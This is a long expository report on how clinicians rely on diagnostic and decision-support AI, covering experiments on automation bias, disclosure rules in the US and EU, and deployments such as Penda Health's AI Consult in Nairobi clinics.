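Expertise in the medical task probably protects clinicians more than general knowledge about AI does, because an expert can check the advice against her own reading. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts with more years of practice gave the AI less weight, although only two of their 28 participants had under five years' experience.

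But experience doesn't make clinicians safe from AI's errors, as the mammography readers with a median of 14 years' practice showed. Experts may also reject more good advice. A specialist who rarely changes her mind will avoid many of the AI's errors but also miss its corrections when she is wrong. In the review, nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts did.

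Clinicians' attitudes before they use a system affect how often they agree with it. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with negative attitudes towards AI agreed with it less. In two others, clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. None of the studies measured whether prior attitudes affected performance. It may take more than one video to change a radiologist's attitude, which could also explain why the mammography trial found no effect.

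Time pressure makes it harder to check anything. In the pathology experiment, the experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. To measure how far they moved towards the AI, the researchers calculated the weight they gave its advice:

weight = distance moved from own estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still remaining to the AI's estimate)

Suppose an expert alone estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%. If she settles on 30% with the AI, she has moved ten of the twenty points towards its estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. The table shows the results with and without the time limit. Errors are in percentage points.

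| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average weight given to AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements reversed by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversed judgements | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Experts relied on the AI more when they had less time, and on average this helped them. The time limit increased their error by 1.7 points when they worked alone but by only 0.5 points when they used AI. Jackson and colleagues describe another study in which AI made up for the effect of a time limit on clinicians' diagnoses.

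Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors from wrong advice more severe, though not more frequent. The last row of the table is consistent with this, but it is based on 19 judgements in each condition, and the errors varied so much that a gap of 8.4 points could easily be chance. The increase in weight is better evidence, because it was statistically significant and drew on nearly all the judgements.

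The formula wrongly counts any change as movement towards the AI. An expert who went from 20% down to 10% when the AI said 40% would get a weight of 0.25. A second analysis that took direction into account still found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and that the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

A ten-second countdown also poorly reproduces the time pressure of a full day's work. A pathologist with a long list of patients can spend longer on a difficult slide and less on an easy one, which these experts could not do.

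### Changing the moment of decision

A hospital can change the timing of the AI's answer instead of preparing clinicians beforehand. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, and the physicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. The AI showed its prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or an explanation written by a language model.

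Written explanations had the greatest effect on laypeople. Lead author Orson Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that they raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. This contrast could come partly from the tasks, since one was a yes-or-no question about a mole and the other an open list of diagnoses. But medical students deferred to incorrect advice more than experienced physicians did, which supports the idea that clinical experience helps.

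In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The results support the claim about beginners better than the claim about experts. Physicians resisted bad explanations, but HospiMedica reports that they performed best when given the prediction without an explanation.

Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation. The findings suggest that software should have clinicians record a diagnosis before it shows them the AI's. This seems a reasonable precaution, because a physician who sees the AI's answer first may never think of an alternative. If she has already written down her own diagnosis, she will at least notice when the AI's is different.

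But more deference does not always mean more errors. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice first. The two findings are compatible if the AI in that study was more accurate than the clinicians, because deferring to it would then have helped. Whether clinicians should see the advice first may depend on whether they or the AI are more likely to be right.

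Committing to an assessment before seeing the AI's can protect clinicians from bad advice, but it may also make them too reluctant to accept good advice. In a study by Ewals and colleagues, physicians recorded their own assessments before seeing the AI's. They gave wrong follow-up advice in 46 assessments and corrected only seven of them afterwards. The AI could not have corrected all 46, because it showed only the nodules it had found and their estimated risk, and gave no follow-up advice.

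Xu and colleagues' results also indicate where a clinician's first opinion is most valuable. The AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but worse when an image contained atypical features or unrelated artefacts. Artefacts would also make a usable label, because a physician can often see them beforehand.

Software could use such differences to decide when to ask users for their opinion before showing its own, much as Ma and colleagues' program did for laypeople. A skin-diagnosis tool could ask for the physician's view first when a photograph contained an artefact, and otherwise show its answer at once. This design would need testing with clinicians, because the software would also have to recognise the artefact.

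Another possibility is to give clinicians a warning about the case in front of them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had trained in AI. They evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two kinds of information:

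- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations.
- An accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the results from three language models of different families.

Physicians given this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had training and only one received the extra information, so this is the best evidence here that telling physicians about an AI's fallibility can improve their decisions.

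The trial did not test the two kinds of information separately, but the traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a red light could show which three recommendations were wrong, whereas the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases. Physicians may also have used the two together, taking the benchmark as a starting point and the light as a reason to depart from it.

The traffic light may work less well in practice than it did in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and these may have been easy for other language models to detect. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material could make the same mistake and show a green light. A physician who had learned to trust the light would then be more likely to accept the error. The next test should therefore use mistakes the AI makes naturally and measure how often the light flags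 them.

Developers can also change which errors the AI makes. The mammography researchers recommend setting tools to miss fewer cancers, because readers can often dismiss a false alarm. But a more sensitive setting usually produces more marks. AuntMinnie reports that readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms without any marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. Harder cases may get more marks, so the marks may not account for the whole difference.

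Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, points out in an editorial quoted by Hall that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its patients.

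## What do current rules require clinicians to be told?

Hospitals can run their own tests, but much of what they can tell clinicians about a new AI system comes from its developer. The law requires developers to disclose some of this information. In the United States and the European Union, most of the required information goes to regulators and hospitals, and hospitals largely decide how much of it reaches clinicians. None of the general rules requires a figure for how well people do the same task.

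### Model cards, Model Facts and instructions for use

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The developer writes it, mainly for other developers and for organisations deciding whether to use the model. It covers the model's intended uses, its data, its performance on different groups and any caveats.

Sendak, Gao and colleagues adapted the idea for clinicians in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020). The team that builds or introduces a model lists its purpose, accuracy, directions for use and warnings on a single page. Their example label, for a model that predicts sepsis at Duke University's hospital, warned against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers had not trained or tested it there. A doctor can apply this warning immediately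 because she knows which ward she is on.

Instructions for use are the manual that a manufacturer supplies with a medical device, and the law regulates their content. They cover installation, maintenance and clinical use, so their readers include technicians and managers as well as clinicians.

All three documents let the writer list known failures, but the writer decides how specific to be. A writer could enter "Performance may vary with image quality", and a radiologist still wouldn't know which images to doubt. Unlike the Human-AI card, none of the three has a set place for human results.

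The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US device labelling regulations | Users of the device | Binding |
| US guidance on AI-enabled devices | Users of the device | Draft, and only a recommendation |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Clinicians | Final, but only a recommendation |
| US certification rules for health record software | Users of the software | Binding on certified developers until 28 December 2026 |
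| EU Medical Device Regulation | Users of the device | Binding |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Hospitals, which must then choose competent staff to oversee the system | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |

### AI that counts as a medical device in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI systems that count as medical devices, including any that analyse medical images. Its regulations require labelling that lets a licensed practitioner "use a device safely and for the purposes for which it is intended". Labelling here includes the manual and other accompanying material.

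Some types of device have stricter rules. Software that finds and helps diagnose suspicious areas on medical images, as many mammography tools do, must come with a detailed summary of its performance tests. If the tests include a reader study, the summary may show how well radiologists performed without the AI, which is close to a human benchmark.

For AI devices in general, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what the labelling should contain:

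- The source, size and make-up of the data used to develop and test the model, and the expertise behind the reference standard.
- Performance measures with confidence intervals.
- Results for subgroups, such as patients of different ages, milder and more severe disease, and different hospitals or scanners.
- Results at each cut-off that a hospital can choose.
- All known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning.

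This list covers much of what clinicians asked for in interviews. The fourth item would also have helped with the hip fracture model, whose sensitivity at Stanford depended heavily on the cut-off. But the list doesn't include human performance on the same cases. It also gives sensitivity, specificity and other measures only as examples, so a manufacturer could choose the AUC, which Dutch clinicians found hard to apply.

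Nothing on the list is compulsory. The document is a draft from January 2025, and "should" in FDA guidance means recommended. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finalising the draft a priority for the following 12 months. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, but they would have good reason to follow it because it describes what FDA reviewers look for.

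FDA's definition of users includes technicians and the administrators who decide how to deploy a device. A hospital could therefore receive everything on the list in a manual that radiologists never read. FDA suggests that manufacturers also show important information on the screen when users need it. This may matter more to clinicians than the length of the list, because a warning about artefacts is most useful beside an affected image. FDA also treats misunderstood or missing information as a safety risk that manufacturers should assess, and recommends usability testing to check whether their precautions work.

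### Decision support outside device law

Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not legally a device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition rules out software that analyses medical images or certain signals. A mammography tool therefore cannot qualify for the exclusion, but a program that suggests a drug from a patient's written records might.

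Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes another condition, set by the law itself. The developer must intend the software to let the clinician "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. If the developer doesn't meet this condition, the software is a medical device and the labelling regulations apply.

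This is the US rule most clearly aimed at the individual clinician, but the basis for a recommendation doesn't show how accurate the program has been. If a program recommends an antibiotic and lists the patient's fever, laboratory results and the relevant guideline, the doctor can check the reasoning but still doesn't know how often the program is right about patients like this one. Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice, as they did with laypeople judging moles.

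FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency now expects clear, accessible documentation from developers who want to stay outside device law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, although FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Rules for medical devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots, are at an earlier stage. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should regulate these devices.

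### The US is dropping its model card requirement

Many predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, reach US clinicians through electronic health record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These "source attributes" include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks and limits, its training data, and how well it performs. None of the 31 measures how well clinicians do the same task.

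Certification is voluntary but hard to avoid in practice. When the government adopted the requirement, certified software supported care delivered by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to government figures in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The rule was therefore the broadest US attempt to give clinicians access to information about predictive tools. It required developers to make the information available but did not require anyone to read it.

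The model card requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing it in December 2025 and finalised the change in October 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule removed only 14, including the model card requirement.

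Certification will also no longer require developers to apply risk management to these tools. ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But Nonalgorithmic observes that many of these tools fall outside FDA's device review, so only the discrimination rule covers them. A sepsis alert that was equally inaccurate for everyone would probably not violate that rule.

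### The European Union

EU law already requires most AI medical devices to come with instructions for use. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must state the device's performance characteristics, remaining risks and any special training users need.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds more specific duties for high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, which covers most software for diagnosis. Article 13 requires instructions that include:

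- The system's intended purpose.
- The accuracy that users can expect and the measures behind it.
- Known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks to health.
- Performance on particular groups of people, where appropriate.
- Information that helps users interpret the output.

Unlike the FDA's list, this one will be binding. It comes close to requiring labelled edge cases, because a developer who knows that a model misses pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain would have to disclose it. Developers could still leave out a failure nobody has looked for, unless it was foreseeable. The article does not require a human benchmark.

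The instructions go to the "deployer", which in medicine is usually the hospital. Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a test of whether a radiologist has understood the instructions. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, since physicians trained in AI were still susceptible to bad advice.

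Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, so it applies to the hospital's duties as well as the developer's. For high-risk systems outside product law, including those for triaging emergency patients, the duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027. Systems on sale before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hospital could use an older mammography tool for years without receiving the new instructions.

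The Act's general duty on AI literacy, in Article 4, took effect earlier, in February 2025. It required developers and organisations using AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient understanding of it, taking account of their training and the setting. The duty applied to hospitals whether or not a system was high-risk, but it did not set a syllabus or require staff to learn a particular system's error rates, so a general course could have met it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on governments to encourage such training. After the EU gave the amendments final approval, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) still advised organisations to document their literacy measures "in a proportionate way". Hospitals should check the amended article before assuming that the original duty still applies in full.

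### How much do developers disclose?

Public documents about approved AI devices have often left out basic facts. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices that FDA approved between 1995 and 2023. Of these summaries, 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the test patients, and 81.6% did not report their age. A radiologist could not have told from most of these summaries whether the test patients resembled her own.

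European products have had similar gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documents of 14 AI products for radiology against a list of questions about transparency. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Missing information included details of training data and limits on where hospitals should use the product.

Both studies looked only at publicly available information. Manufacturers may give hospitals fuller instructions, so customers probably receive more information than the figures suggest. The studies also cover products approved before FDA's 2025 draft, and manufacturers may disclose more about newer ones. But when only customers can see the full manual, independent researchers can't easily compare products or check a manufacturer's claims.

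### Do clinicians read and understand the labels?

One of ONC's reasons for dropping the requirement was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. This is plausible, given how little time they have, but low use doesn't show that the information was useless. The cards may have been hard to find, or so technical that clinicians gave up on them after the first try.

There is even less evidence about understanding. Mingels and colleagues asked people which format they preferred but did not test what they had understood. Ewals and colleagues tested physicians' understanding, but after a tutorial with example scans rather than a label. A useful experiment would give clinicians a label and a series of patients, then ask which patients the tool was unsuitable for and how far to trust an alarm. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with a Model Facts label or with the 31 source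 attributes.

### Is disclosure worth the burden?

When the US government adopted the disclosure requirement in 2023, it argued in an announcement reposted by Health IT Answers that clinicians would get a consistent set of basic information and could judge for themselves whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. The experiments on accuracy figures give some reason to doubt this, because an overall figure alone does little to help people tell right advice from wrong.

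Three years later, ONC gave more weight to the cost. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that lighter requirements will give developers more time for healthcare providers' specific needs and increase competition. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, a figure that Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) also reports. That estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what the model cards alone cost.

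According to Reed Smith, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. The requirement had been in effect for less than a year, which was hardly enough time to measure a benefit to patients.

A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy AI tools and check their safety, not clinicians on the ward. This is the best argument for disclosure, because one person on a hospital's AI committee can read a long document and turn it into a one-line warning for hundreds of doctors. The number of doctors who open the document is therefore a poor measure of its value. The committee can also compare the developer's stated accuracy with the tool's results on local patients. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* likewise describes the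 source attributes as material for structured model cards and for an organisation's own evaluation.

After 28 December, US hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 attributes at purchase and with every model update. Hospitals could also ask for what the federal list lacked, such as clinicians' results on the developer's test cases. Large hospital groups will probably get this more easily than small rural hospitals, which have less bargaining power and may have nobody with time to read the answers.

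## What happens to reliance in everyday practice?

After a hospital buys an AI system and briefs its staff, it still has to find out how they use it. In most experiments so far, clinicians used AI for a few hours on cases that researchers had chosen, whereas in everyday work they use it for months, with patients waiting and their decisions on record.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most patients. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which newer models have since surpassed. Clinicians had to press a button to get its advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of visits in which clinicians asked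 for advice rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. In interviews, staff described early scepticism that faded with repeated training and support from colleagues.

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 uses GPT-4o and works without a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

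- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, which she can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. She has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but she can leave her decision as it is.

If a clinical officer changes her decision, the software checks it again. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the software had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which she would have missed "on any other day".

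From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", generating alerts but not displaying them. Penda could therefore count the alerts these clinicians would have received and compare the two groups.

### Champions, coaching and personal scores

Penda mainly measured the share of visits "left in red", in which the last check of some part of the record was still red. In the first month, the clinicians who could see the alerts had received training but little further encouragement. They left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same as the clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and worried that clinicians were not acting on them.

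In March they began a campaign to change this:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic, called peer champions, explained the tool's strengths and limitations and coached others individually.
- Teaching sessions covered real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care.
- Each clinician received a personal left-in-red rate and a ranking against colleagues. Many were surprised by theirs.
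- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest in the tool altogether.

The campaign probably contributed to the fall, but Penda also fixed the software at about the same time. In the first weeks, alerts often arrived too late to be useful, and red ones did not always appear. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and rewrote the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics did not have. Coaches also persuaded clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines.

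Comparing the two groups cannot separate these causes, because only clinicians with the tool got the faster software, the explanations, the coaching and the rankings. It only rules out causes that affected everyone, such as a seasonal change in illnesses. To measure the effect of onboarding, Penda would have had to give all clinicians the same working software and randomly choose which ones received the explanations and coaching.

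### Effects on errors and patients

To measure errors, 108 physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors than those without it.

| Type of error | First month | After the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
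| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects in the second column as evidence for active support. They may be right, but the difference between the two periods in diagnosis and treatment could easily be due to chance, and the software fixes would explain it just as well.

The published figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, compared with 49% with it. These rates are very high, and UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the high baseline and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the result. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 for treatment. They also saw only the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so those clinicians might have seemed to make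 fewer errors because they described the same care more fully. OpenAI funded the research, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference was not significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

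A larger trial followed almost immediately and tested the effect on patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned hospital care and missed diagnoses.

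Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a much smaller reduction, so a modest benefit remains possible. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the AI tool.

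The two groups may also have been more alike than the researchers intended. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians without the tool had probably used it before and could have kept what they had learned.

### Acting on alerts and rejecting wrong ones

The left-in-red rate counts every unresolved alert against the clinician, including those she was right to reject. One clinician complained that the tool gave a red alert for injected medicines even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. If the injection was right, the clinician was correct to leave the alert red, but doing so would have worsened that clinician's score.

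In the later trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who followed all 1,000 would have a perfect left-in-red rate despite following 42 pieces of bad advice. A clinician who rejected only those 42 would have shown better judgement but would usually look worse on the measure.

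By the end of the rollout, the best-scoring tenth of clinicians were leaving no visits in red. They may have been excellent clinicians who received only correct alerts or who explained their reasons in the notes until the alert cleared, but they may also have been giving in to every alert. The share of visits left in red isn't enough to tell which.

Still, the advice was good enough that it was reasonable to encourage clinicians to follow more of it. In the trial, which added no incentives, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Most of the room for improvement was therefore probably in correcting under-reliance. But Penda's teaching examples were visits in which acting on an alert had helped, so they could not teach clinicians what a wrong alert looks like.

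Some evidence suggests that she would need to learn this. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press the button. All the clinicians had attended an orientation that covered the tool's limitations, including that it could make errors. A panel of physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and at least part of it appeared in the final notes of 67 (58%). By contrast, clinicians took up only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient.

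This comparison is unfair to the clinicians, although it seems to show the opposite of appropriate reliance. An audit of the most serious cases found that many were matters of judgement, and that in most of them the AI had left something out, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. In such a case, a clinician who changes nothing counts as following the bad advice, whereas to follow good advice about a risk she has to change her plan. Clinicians who tend to stick with their first decision would produce the same pattern even if they didn't trust the AI at all. The 58% therefore overstates how often the AI led clinicians into an error. Researchers disagree about how to count over-reliance for the same reason. The reviewers found no patients who had come to harm as a result.

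Clinicians also need to know how reliable a green tick is. In the 2025 rollout, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour. These figures would be useful in onboarding because they show that a green tick for diagnosis means an error is less likely but does not rule it out, and that a green tick for the choice of tests should not reassure clinicians.

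### When the AI's answer stays on file

Penda's clinicians knew that managers could see which alerts they had left unresolved. Radiologists may feel a similar pressure if the hospital keeps the AI's results, because a lawyer could later discover that the AI had flagged a cancer that the radiologist dismissed.

An experiment published in 2023 tested whether this affects what radiologists do. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read first without AI, and then with results that supposedly came from different AI programs. The researchers had written these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. In one session the radiologists heard that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that nobody would save them. In the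 last session the results stayed on file and a box marked any suspicious area.

The researchers excluded one radiologist who had guessed the study's purpose. The table shows the other five radiologists' errors on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" (4 X-rays) | Unneeded scans when the AI result was "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
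| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result not saved | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists followed wrong AI results somewhat more often when the results would be kept on file. The difference was about two decisions out of 40 for unneeded scans, which was significant, and about one out of 20 for missed cancers, which was not. Seeing a wrong result at all had a much larger effect than keeping it on file did. The radiologists had heard before each session with AI that the program's AUC was above 0.85, but they still made these errors.

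The box may have helped by leaving radiologists more attention for the rest of the image, but the session with boxes always came last, after they had read the X-rays three times. The effect of keeping a record could be larger in a hospital, where a patient might sue, than in the experiment, where the radiologists knew that their decisions had no legal consequences.

The fear of blame has some basis. In a randomised experiment, 652 adults judged a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 judged one sued for missing lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality than when it had missed it too. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to accept alarms she believes are false.

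Some participants also learned how often the AI's results were wrong. If the AI had missed the abnormality, they read that 1% of its all-clears were wrong (the false omission rate). If it had flagged the abnormality, they read that 50% of its alarms were false (the false discovery rate). Both figures made participants more lenient towards the radiologist, although the effect was clear for the brain bleed and less clear for lung cancer.

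The 50% figure helps explain why a careful radiologist might dismiss an alarm. The 1% figure may instead suggest that an abnormality must have been hard to see if such a reliable program missed it. Hospitals already need both figures for onboarding, and keeping them on record could also help a radiologist defend a reasonable decision to overrule the AI. But the participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. The experiment also did not test whether radiologists would reject more false alarms if they knew the figures could help defend them.

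A hospital can reduce the pressure more directly by letting clinicians record why they disagreed with the AI. At Penda, for example, a clinician could have written that the patient was vomiting, and managers could have left that alert out of that clinician's score. These notes would also give the hospital a list of suspected AI errors to investigate.

### Use after the first weeks

Clinicians may also stop using the AI, whatever they learned about it at the start. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in a large emergency department. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. Over four weeks, the share of cases in which doctors used the tool fell from 68% to 30%. Obvious mistakes probably don't explain the decline,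 because experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

Doctors also used the tool less as each shift went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each hour worked. A doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later. Yesil plausibly attributes this to fatigue, but later hours may also be busier or involve different patients. Fatigue within a shift cannot by itself explain the decline from week to week, since doctors start each shift rested. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which cases the tool helped with. They continued to favour it when consulting radiology.

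Doctors' reliance might have become more appropriate as use fell if they had stopped opening the tool only for simple cases. If they stopped because they were tired, they lost its help when they were probably most likely to make mistakes. A hospital therefore needs to know how often clinicians use a tool, and in which cases and at what hours they stop using it.

Penda avoided part of this problem by removing the button. But clinicians can also tire of automatic alerts and start to ignore them if they appear too often. In early tests, the tool gave a red alert for almost any gap in a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Responding to alerts also takes time. In the 2025 rollout, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

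### Testing before launch

The figures in the developer's manual may not hold at a particular hospital. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, describes tools that performed worse on new patients at several hospitals than on stored records. The tools were still useful, and the review reports fewer deaths among high-risk patients. But clinicians who had learned only the original figures would have expected too much.

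A hospital can get local figures before anyone relies on the AI by running it in shadow mode. The software runs on the hospital's own patients for some weeks without showing clinicians its results, and the hospital then compares those results with the diagnoses that later tests confirm. From this comparison, it can calculate how many alarms and all-clears are wrong and pick practice cases from its own scanners and wards. Penda used shadow mode to create a comparison group, but hospitals could also use it to get local figures.

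A silent test cannot show how people will respond to the software, or whether it will work when everyone uses it at once. Penda's staff had tested the new AI Consult extensively before launch, but the slow responses appeared only when many clinicians began using it together. Staff discovered the problem by sitting with clinicians at every clinic as they worked. A hospital should therefore probably follow the silent test with a short supervised period in a few departments.

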